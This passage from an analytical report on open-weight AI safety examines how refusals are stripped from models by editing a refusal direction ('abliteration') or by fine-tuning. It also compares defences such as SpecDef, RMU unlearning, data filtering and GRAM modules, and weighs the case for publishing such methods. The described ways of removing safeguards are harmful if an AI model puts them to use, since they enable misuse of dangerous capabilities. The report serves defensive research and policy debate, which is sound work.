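The limit follows from two theorems. The first assumes that the data are bounded and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices cannot greatly magnify signals or slopes. Under these conditions, a defender can raise curvature indefinitely while preserving the model's behaviour only by changing the weight matrices. The researchers argue that common architectures, including transformers, meet these conditions under mild further assumptions.

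The second theorem limits how many layers an attacker must add to undo such a defence. Let *M* be the largest factor by which any of the model's *n* weight matrices can stretch a signal. An attacker who splits each matrix into *k* smaller steps can reduce that factor to the *k*-th root of *M*, using at most (*k* − 1) × *n* extra layers. If *M* is 1,000,000, two steps reduce it to 1,000, three to 100 and six to 10. If the defender squares *M*, to a trillion, the number of steps needed to reach 10 only doubles, from six to twelve.

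In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the defence required a model roughly 4 to 10 times as large as the defended one, depending on the multiplier. With the largest multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This slowdown would hardly hinder a state, though it would be a nuisance for an amateur. But the attacker has to understand the defence, and the simpler countermeasures the researchers tried destroyed the model.

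Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where an attacker is. Slowing down training can provide safety, for example by preventing a customer from removing refusals by accident. But SpecDef has a serious drawback even for that purpose, because it blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless kind that is a main reason for releasing open weights.

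The theorems cover only further training. They concern how many steps it takes to reduce a loss, and someone who zeroes weights or erases a direction takes no such steps. The researchers state that their work does not address attacks on a model as it runs. They did not test SpecDef against direct edits, but it probably offers no protection, because it preserves the model's behaviour and should leave most of its activations, including any refusal direction, unchanged.

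The theorems apply only to defences that work by controlling the speed of training, so they do not rule out other kinds. The researchers suggest exploring encryption and hardware that verifies what it runs, though such measures would restrict how people can use the model.

### What attribution adds for an attacker

Since fine-tuning already removes refusals so reliably, it is fair to ask whether attribution makes an attacker much more dangerous.

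Finding a refusal direction requires less data than fine-tuning on harmful data. Fine-tuning requires examples of compliant answers, and Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 in their main tests. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction with only a few hundred requests and no harmful answers. But the fine-tuning experiment on Llama 3 70B needed only 64 examples, and researchers have published large collections of them. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is a meaningful obstacle.

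Estimating a direction also takes less compute than fine-tuning, but the saving is small in absolute terms. It takes a few hundred runs of the model, plus some tests to choose among the candidates, and running a model needs much less memory than training it. But fine-tuning is also cheap, and Casper and colleagues write that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates about $200 for 10,000 steps on a relatively small model. The same post notes that there is little rigorous research on how tamper resistance changes with model size, so these figures may be a poor guide to the largest models, such as GLM-5.3, which cost Anthropic thousands of dollars to edit.

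Neither approach takes much skill on an undefended model, because ready-made software exists for both. But an attacker facing tamper-resistant training may have to search through many settings, and undoing SpecDef takes some mathematical understanding. A decoy or a disguised refusal direction makes attribution difficult, so fine-tuning may be the easier choice.

Attribution's clearest advantage over fine-tuning is probably that it preserves more of a model's ability. When Arditi and colleagues erased one direction from their models, scores on broad tests barely changed. Fine-tuning can nearly destroy a model if the attacker cares only about harmfulness, which is why TamperBench had to cap the loss of ability. The comparison is loose, though, because TamperBench looked for the most harmful model within that cap, not the one that lost the least ability, and the two studies used different models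 and tests. The advantage also depends on the kind of edit, since deleting individual weights did much more damage to Llama 2.

On an undefended model, attribution mostly saves an attacker effort and may leave the model slightly more capable. It helps much more when a developer has protected the model only against fine-tuning, because the attacker can remove the refusals without any training. INSEP's results show that the reverse is also true. A developer who wants to claim tamper resistance therefore has to test both attacks on the same model, separately and in combination, since a few steps of fine-tuning might restore a weakness that a later edit can exploit.

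## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Editing and fine-tuning work so well because they only have to stop the model from refusing. If a model never learned a subject, the same edit makes it answer, but the answers are wrong. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text with the medical content removed. When asked about bone cysts, one of these models called them a type of bacteria.

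Refusal training lowers a model's compliance, which an edit can restore, but an edit can't restore the accuracy a model lacks because it is missing the knowledge. An attacker has to supply the missing information, either by training the model on it or by putting it in the prompt. Attribution doesn't help with either, because it can only find what the weights contain.

It is hard to tell whether knowledge is really missing. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, and point out that current tests often miss suppressed capabilities. Researchers therefore usually measure how much further training brings the knowledge back.

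### Unlearning after training

The cheapest approach would be to take the knowledge out of a finished model. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, trains the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = (distance of states for hazardous text from a random target)² + *α* × (distance of states for ordinary text from their original values)²

The first term scrambles the model's internal states when it reads hazardous text. The second preserves its other abilities, and *α* sets the balance.

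In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would score 25%. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, and its accuracy rose to 78.3%. This data could hardly have taught the model virology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

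Jin and colleagues tried nine unlearning methods on three models. After the same fine-tuning, every model that unlearning had left usable scored at least 60% on biology.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove hazardous documents before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest, about 8%, go to a small classifier that assesses the text as a whole, so that a harmless article mentioning pathogens can stay. Because the classifier processes only these documents, it needs less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

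The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the main pretraining data, they chose the stricter option and discarded everything the blocklist caught. They used the classifier for only one of the two main filtered models, in a shorter final phase of training.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their performance on subjects outside biology did not drop.

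O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards tested that are added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breakers, a defence that also failed in TamperBench.

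In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can run it can probably run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and cover only material its makers considered safe enough to share for research. A collection of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how good it would have to be for the attack to work.

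The models were also weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, so the experiment shows that filtering can keep out a modest amount of knowledge, but it doesn't show that filtering would work as well for a leading model.

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole documents or individual tokens from the training data. Removing tokens lets a developer keep the rest of a document that mentions medicine only in passing. They measured the damage by how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the full training run after removing tokens and 1/30 after removing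 documents.

Filtering was also harder to undo with fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovering medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU. But as models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering shrank relative to pretraining.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject has been filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in needless refusals. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training, but the results depend on the type of filter.

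Other training methods might also strengthen the protection that filtering provides. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning then needed over 20 times as many tokens to reach the unfiltered model's level as it did after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

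### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

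This is a serious limit for open-weight models, because whoever runs one also controls its prompts and can connect it to a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences, but for this reason recommends against relying on it alone.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because someone with a search tool could read the documents without its help. This argument is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a capable model that could combine dozens of papers and work out why an experiment had failed. A multiple-choice test does not measure those abilities.

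### Giving dangerous knowledge a removable place

Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wanted to serve them would have to train a second model on unfiltered data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to avoid this, in which the developer decides in advance which part of a network will learn from which data, and can later delete that part.

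Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed this into selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer for an unwanted subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, the whole model contributes to the prediction, but only the reserved part learns. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining text trains the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved part's weights to zero.

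They tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring its biology to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of fine-tuning. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment took just as long, while a model treated with RMU took only 50 steps. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

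The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The remaining model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

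GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Before training, they add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to the MLP in every layer for each category of dangerous knowledge. With four categories, the output becomes

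MLP output = general part + *m*₁ × module 1 + *m*₂ × module 2 + *m*₃ × module 3 + *m*₄ × module 4

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The kind of text determines what runs and what learns.

| Training text | General weights | Virology module | Other modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Run, and learn part of the time | Runs and learns | Off |
| General | Run and learn | Usually off | Usually off |

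The researchers occasionally switch on a random module while training the model on general text, so that general ability does not depend on which modules are present. After training, the developer can delete a module or leave it in for trusted users. One training run with four modules gives 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it says that only the virology module learns from virology text. In the main experiment, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches of this text. This makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but deleting the module then leaves some of the knowledge behind.

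Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio to measure how much knowledge remains. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. They first tried GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic. With a topic's module on, the model scored 0.99 on that topic. With the module off, it scored 0.61 on a typical topic, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. The last two scores are well above 0 because general knowledge of English is enough to predict much of any story.

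The next test used a model with 800 million parameters and real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting modules removed knowledge of these subjects about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, a method of unlearning after training, but restored much less knowledge after GRAM or filtering. When the researchers labelled only half the data, the model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which had let all the unlabelled dangerous text through.

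Finally, they trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. The larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in a post about the work. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single run.

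The fine-tuning attack was mild, using about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is unknown how well GRAM would resist a determined attacker. It is also unknown whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or to refuse, would spread the knowledge or weaken the separation. The researchers measured how well the models predict text, but did not test whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

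### Deleting knowledge instead of refusals

If a small part of a model is critical to its refusals, an attacker can delete that part and keep the dangerous knowledge. With these methods, a developer can instead delete the dangerous knowledge before release, provided a small part of the model holds it, and nobody who downloads the model can switch it back on. Roland and colleagues suggest this use for open-weight models.

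The developer still has the harder task, because none of the knowledge can remain elsewhere in the model. Selective gradient masking and GRAM make this more plausible because they assign the knowledge a location during training instead of searching for it afterwards. Boglioni and colleagues' experiments with invented personal details suggested that knowing where information is actually stored can make its deletion more durable.

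Jin and colleagues tried to do the same with models that were already pretrained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and subtract how often it picks the same expert for ordinary text. This resembles the attribution method of Wei and colleagues, who also excluded the parts that ordinary tasks need. Jin and colleagues then copy the experts with the largest differences, train the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, and delete the copies.

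On three models, deletion alone lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79–83% to 63–70%. A round of unlearning with RMU then lowered it to 30–34%, a larger drop than deletion had caused.

In REX's best result, the Qwen3.5 model scored only 42.8% after fine-tuning, far below the 78.3% reached after RMU alone. But in that test the researchers put the deleted experts back, fine-tuned the whole model and deleted them again. The developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the model has only the reduced version. When the researchers fine-tuned the reduced versions directly, accuracy rose to 56–65%, still below the 72–81% they measured when they used the same unlearning step without moving any knowledge first. However, the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences, and training on hazardous biology would probably restore more of the removed knowledge.

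### Entangled knowledge and general skill

Dangerous knowledge is rarely separate from useful knowledge. After REX, one model scored 68.2% on exam subjects close to biology and health, compared with 85.8% after unlearning alone. On all other subjects the two versions differed by only a point. Deletion seems to have been more thorough than unlearning, but it also removed ordinary biology. A medical student using the model would notice the loss, even though its average score fell only slightly.

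Some critics conclude that removing dangerous knowledge without damaging general reasoning is practically impossible. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that imperfect removal still makes misuse harder for attackers, most of whom have limited resources. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on what honest users lose through the removal.

Filtering the data takes little computing power but produces many mistakes. According to figures cited by Shilov and colleagues, the *Deep Ignorance* filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so more than half of the discarded text was harmless. Missed documents may matter more as models improve, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. They also cite evidence that models can infer facts from hints scattered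 through their training data, so even removing every hazardous document might not be enough. A developer who discovers such a gap after pretraining may have to retrain the model from scratch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no special knowledge. In earlier studies they cite, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts.

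Cyberattacks are a particularly difficult case because they depend heavily on programming and debugging, which are among the main uses of these models. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence. Both GRAM and REX included cybersecurity, but the researchers tested only how well the models predicted research papers or answered multiple-choice questions, not whether they could write a working exploit. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came entirely from training after the base model was finished, so filtering the pretraining data could not by itself have prevented them. Withholding knowledge is more promising for biology, and it is also more necessary there because defenders have no quick fix.

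## The case for and against publishing the methods

Wei et al. and Arditi et al. knew that their experiments could help people remove refusals from models. Both teams published their work and code anyway, and explained why in their papers. Two years later, we can check their reasons against what happened.

### What the researchers said in 2024

Wei and colleagues accepted that adversaries might use their work but thought the benefits outweighed the risk. They argued that Meta had already released Llama 2 models with no safety training, so experiments on the chat versions added no risk. They also pointed out that fine-tuning could already remove refusals with few resources. They expected exposing the weakness to encourage stronger safeguards.

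The argument about base models, which have gone through pretraining only, was fair for Llama 2 but slightly too strong. A base model continues text instead of following instructions, so it needs more training before it is as useful as a chat model without refusals. The argument fails for GLM-5.3 because that model gained its extra hacking skill after pretraining. Editing the finished model removes the refusals but keeps this skill, which a base model would lack. The argument also covered only the models in the experiments, and Orgad and colleagues later showed that the method works on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 too.

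The hope for stronger safeguards has partly come true. Wei and colleagues suggested making safety-critical parts harder to isolate, and several groups have since tried to do so. Voss (2026) reports in *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* that optimising one of these newer defences, the decoy defence of Muhamed and colleagues, takes 30 to 450 times fewer resources per configuration than defences that retrain the model. But this research has not yet made leading open-weight models much harder to edit. GLM-5.3 came out more than two years after both papers, and an edited version complied in every run of Anthropic's test.

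The comparison with fine-tuning has held up best, because fine-tuning is still cheap. But the number of people who remove refusals depends on more than cost. If most of them use ready-made editing tools, as Muhamed and colleagues argue, the published methods changed what people do, even though a cheap alternative already existed. The methods probably made little difference to skilled attackers, but more to people who would never have assembled a training set.

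Arditi and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning, and were franker about the difference. They wrote that their method could remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They acknowledged that it "marginally lowers the bar", but did not believe it substantially changed the risk of releasing open weights. They thought the models of 2024 posed a relatively low risk of misuse, but warned that the risk could soon become significant.

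A published method can still be tried on every later model, so the low risk from Llama 3 in 2024 is little evidence that the risk from GLM-5.3 in 2026 is low. But the prospect of more capable models is also a reason to publish early. Revealing a weakness does less damage before those models arrive, and it gives developers and governments time to respond.

It is less clear whether they have used that time well. Arditi and colleagues hoped that scientific agreement about the limits of safeguards would inform policy. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of it, but a year later CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed.

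In November 2026, Arditi described to Stokel-Walker mixed feelings about whether models without refusals should be freely available. These comments show unease about how people use the finding but are not a judgement on the decision to publish it.

### From a forum post to a commercial product

The idea of extracting a refusal direction predates the paper. Arditi and colleagues credit Nina Rimsky, one of the team, with first proposing in 2023 that they try it. Arditi and Obeso described early experiments on Llama 2 in a forum post that year. A later post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, set out the main result, and a note dated 18 June 2024 announced that the paper was available. Arditi and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the same year.

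By December 2025, the technique had led to several open-source programs, according to *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025). Early users often had to choose settings by hand and check results with improvised tests. In March 2026, *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) described software that automates this work, and estimated that it has lowered the requirement from a "researcher with time" to a "user with a capable workstation".

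A start-up later made commercial use of such methods. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 without the built-in refusals on 31 August 2026, three days after the model's weights appeared. The company said the model kept its reasoning and programming abilities and was meant for offensive security work and for testing AI systems. It also said its models would not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. It calls the process by the name that Arditi and colleagues had given their weight edit.

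商傳媒 quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. In August, the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but it did not cover open-source models.

This sequence is good evidence that the tools drew on the published finding. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* traces the programs directly to the work of Arditi and colleagues. Several programs existed within 18 months of Arditi and colleagues' paper, and a company was offering an edited model within 27 months. The programs may have appeared much sooner than 18 months, because they existed before anyone surveyed them.

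If Arditi and colleagues had not published the refusal direction, someone else would probably have found it before long, although the dates cannot confirm this and nobody can say how soon. Much of what the method needed was already public. Other researchers had used differences between averages to find directions, and had erased directions from activations to remove a concept. Arditi and colleagues cite two groups that had compared harmful and harmless requests to find a direction for harmfulness. Wei and colleagues had weakened refusals with low-rank edits.

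If another team would have published the same result 12 months later, the paper would have brought forward both the misuse and the work on defences by about a year, but had little effect on what people could do to GLM-5.3 in 2026. If nobody else would have found the result, the paper would be partly responsible for everything that followed, good and bad. The likelihood of independent discovery therefore reduces both the benefits and the harms of publishing. It favours publication mainly if the other discoverer might have kept the result secret and used it while developers still trusted their models' refusals. That danger was limited here because developers already knew that fine-tuning could remove refusals.

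The sequence also runs only from a paper to tools and edited models. There is little public evidence that people have used those models to cause harm they could not have caused otherwise.

### The wider debate about interpretability

By 2023, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, were already debating how much of their work to publish. Their main worry was that understanding networks better would help companies build more powerful models before anyone knew how to make them safe. Misuse of existing models was a lesser concern. Far more money and effort go into making models capable than into making them safe, so a freely available insight might speed up capabilities work more than safety work.

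Supporters of publication reply that interpretability has contributed to very few advances in capability. A small field also needs to attract new researchers and find its mistakes, and publishing helps with both. Some add that the indirect effects of a finding are too hard to predict, and that trying to guard against all of them would paralyse research.

But the lack of harm from past publications may be a poor guide to the effects of future ones. If interpretability has had little effect on capabilities because it is not yet very good, the improvements that make it more useful for safety will also make it riskier. A few findings probably also account for most of the effect of publishing, so five minor papers that did no damage are weak evidence that a major one will do none.

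The discovery of the refusal direction supports this warning, though the harm took a different form. The finding showed how to remove a safeguard from models but did not make them more capable. Arditi and colleagues presented the finding, which they used to jailbreak models, as a concrete demonstration that studying a model's internals can be practically useful.

A more optimistic argument draws on biosecurity. Better ventilation protects people from many diseases and helps nobody create one, so publishing research on it gives defenders an advantage. Publishing research on making viruses more dangerous gives attackers one. On this view, general tools for inspecting neural networks mostly help defenders, because they can reveal hidden faults in a model, but a detailed understanding of one behaviour may give defenders almost no advantage.

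Who gains from understanding refusal depends on who has the model's weights. The developer of a closed model can use a published finding to build a monitor, such as the filter that Zhao and colleagues made from a model's activations, while outsiders have no weights to edit. With an open-weight model, attackers have the same access as the developer. The developer has to settle on a defence before release, and attackers can then study the finished model for years.

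One proposed compromise is to show risky findings to a small group of trusted people first and publish the rest widely. Some would go further and have interpretability researchers share their work freely, but only with each other. This would probably need confidentiality agreements and some way of vetting members to work beyond a single organisation. It could also exclude newcomers such as Arditi, an independent researcher who began the project in a mentoring programme.

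Another view is that researchers should rarely start work that they expect to be too dangerous to publish. This is sensible when the danger is foreseeable. But Arditi's team set out to find a circuit, and to rule the project out in advance they would have had to foresee a result they did not expect.

### Refusal as censorship

All these arguments rely on the premise that refusals are worth protecting. Whether they are depends on what the model refuses and who decided that it should. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, warn that the methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing history or politics. The paper won the Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, according to *ICML 2026* (2026), an announcement by LMU, Ball's university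 in Munich.

Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. They also cite journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. As an example of private influence, Ball and Hackemann point to changes that Elon Musk's company made to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

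Ball and Hackemann also compare how deeply different methods affect a model. A system prompt is easy to change, and its effect is superficial. Refusal training lasts longer, although more training can undo it. Filtering the pretraining data has the deepest effect, which makes it one of the most durable safeguards against misuse. A government that wanted to keep a model from discussing a massacre would value that durability as much as a developer who wanted to keep it from learning virology.

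Methods for removing refusals could therefore help people get around political restrictions. Ball and Hackemann describe, but do not endorse, the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get past internet censorship. It is less clear how well a standard edit would work for this purpose. Joad and colleagues found that refusals for different reasons have partly separate directions, so an edit based on requests about bombs and fraud might leave some political refusals in place. The edit also couldn't restore relevant history that a developer had filtered from the model's training data.

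Reboot's *ai alignment is censorship* goes further, arguing that alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is censorship by design and in practice because it works by limiting what models can say. Weidmann, whose software removes refusals, also calls safety training "censorship", according to Stokel-Walker.

Although the mechanisms are similar, not every refusal is equally objectionable. Ball and Hackemann offer a better test. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. Refusing to help someone make a nerve agent would not normally meet either condition, while hiding information about the Tiananmen Square massacre clearly meets the first.

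They want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists, and because faulty alignment has already contributed to suicides. They call for a variety of competing models and for tests that can show what a model suppresses, even without its developer's cooperation.

Attribution could help with such tests. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), Hackemann notes that a model may refuse a question because someone aligned it to withhold the answer rather than because it lacks the knowledge. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the refusal and checking whether the model then answers correctly. The censorship concern is therefore a stronger reason to publish ways of finding what models withhold than to publish software that removes every refusal at once, but the two are hard to separate because the test itself removes a refusal.

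Ball and Hackemann also want researchers to be more honest about how others could misuse their work. They cite an analysis of impact statements from NeurIPS 2020, which found that most authors treated the subject superficially and stressed the benefits. ICML still allows authors a single stock sentence if their work raises only well-established issues. The statements by Wei's and Arditi's teams are much better, because they make claims that others can check. Still, such statements appear only in papers that researchers have decided to publish, so they unsurprisingly favour publication.

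### Why safety research needs open methods

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight models requires openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. The history of tamper-resistant training supports their argument. Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that RepNoise was fragile by rerunning its developers' code, which they could not have done if the code had been private.

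Missing details make it hard to compare data filtering efforts precisely. Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, but Casper and colleagues cite another study in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing the filtering took.

Defenders also need access to strong attacks. A developer who tested the decoy defence only against the standard attack would have badly overestimated its protection. Even automated removal software has a defensive use, since INSEP and the decoy defence were both tested against it.

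Openness also lets people without a commercial stake check claims about danger. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race within the United States as with safety. If only the companies that sell closed models could study how refusals fail, outsiders would have little way of telling whether a warning was justified or just served those companies' interests.

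The case for openness is strongest for results and test procedures, and weakest for software that mainly saves effort. A paper can report how well an attack works without including a program that anyone can run, and a government institute can test a defence with code that is not public.

### Ways of disclosing a finding

In 2024 both teams chose full release, the option that makes a result easiest to check but also easiest to misuse. Withholding the code makes both harder, but how much harder depends on the method. Withholding the code for the refusal direction would have achieved little, because the calculation consists of averages, a subtraction and a projection, and a competent programmer could have rebuilt it from the paper. Withholding code makes more sense when a method depends on a long search or many undocumented choices. Researchers can then share the code with selected testers,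 though whoever selects them may favour large institutions.

Another option is to follow software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and waits for a fix before publishing. This works because an update replaces the faulty version on most users' machines. Nobody can recall the existing copies of an open-weight model. Z.ai could release a sturdier GLM-5.3, but anyone who wanted to remove the refusals would keep the old one. A 90-day delay would therefore leave every model already in circulation as vulnerable as before.

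Private notice also has to reach the right people. Arditi's team studied models from only four companies, which it could easily have contacted. But Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries. Most of the people who publish modified versions would never receive the warning.

Delaying publication can still protect unreleased models. Suppose a researcher warns a developer in June, the developer needs three months to add a defence, and it plans to release one model in July and another in October. The July model will be vulnerable unless the developer postpones it, but the October model can include the defence. If the researcher waits until October to publish, attackers will have had less time to prepare for that model. The delay is worthwhile only if a useful defence exists, the developer adopts it, and nobody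 else publishes the attack first. The benefit may last, because people lose interest in old models as better ones appear, and an edited Llama 2, for example, poses little threat today.

Staged releases, in which a developer gives limited access before publishing the weights, allow time for such private warnings. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which would have been far too short to filter the data and pretrain a new model, but long enough to cancel the release or apply a quick defence. Once the weights were public, a private warning could only have helped with the next model.

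Researchers could also wait until they can publish an attack together with a defence. This gives developers something to act on, but it could postpone an important warning for years, since nobody has found a defence that reliably survives fine-tuning. A weak defence can also lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe to release. Researchers therefore need to test the defence against an attacker who has read the paper. Even if it passes, it may come too late for models whose original weights are already public.
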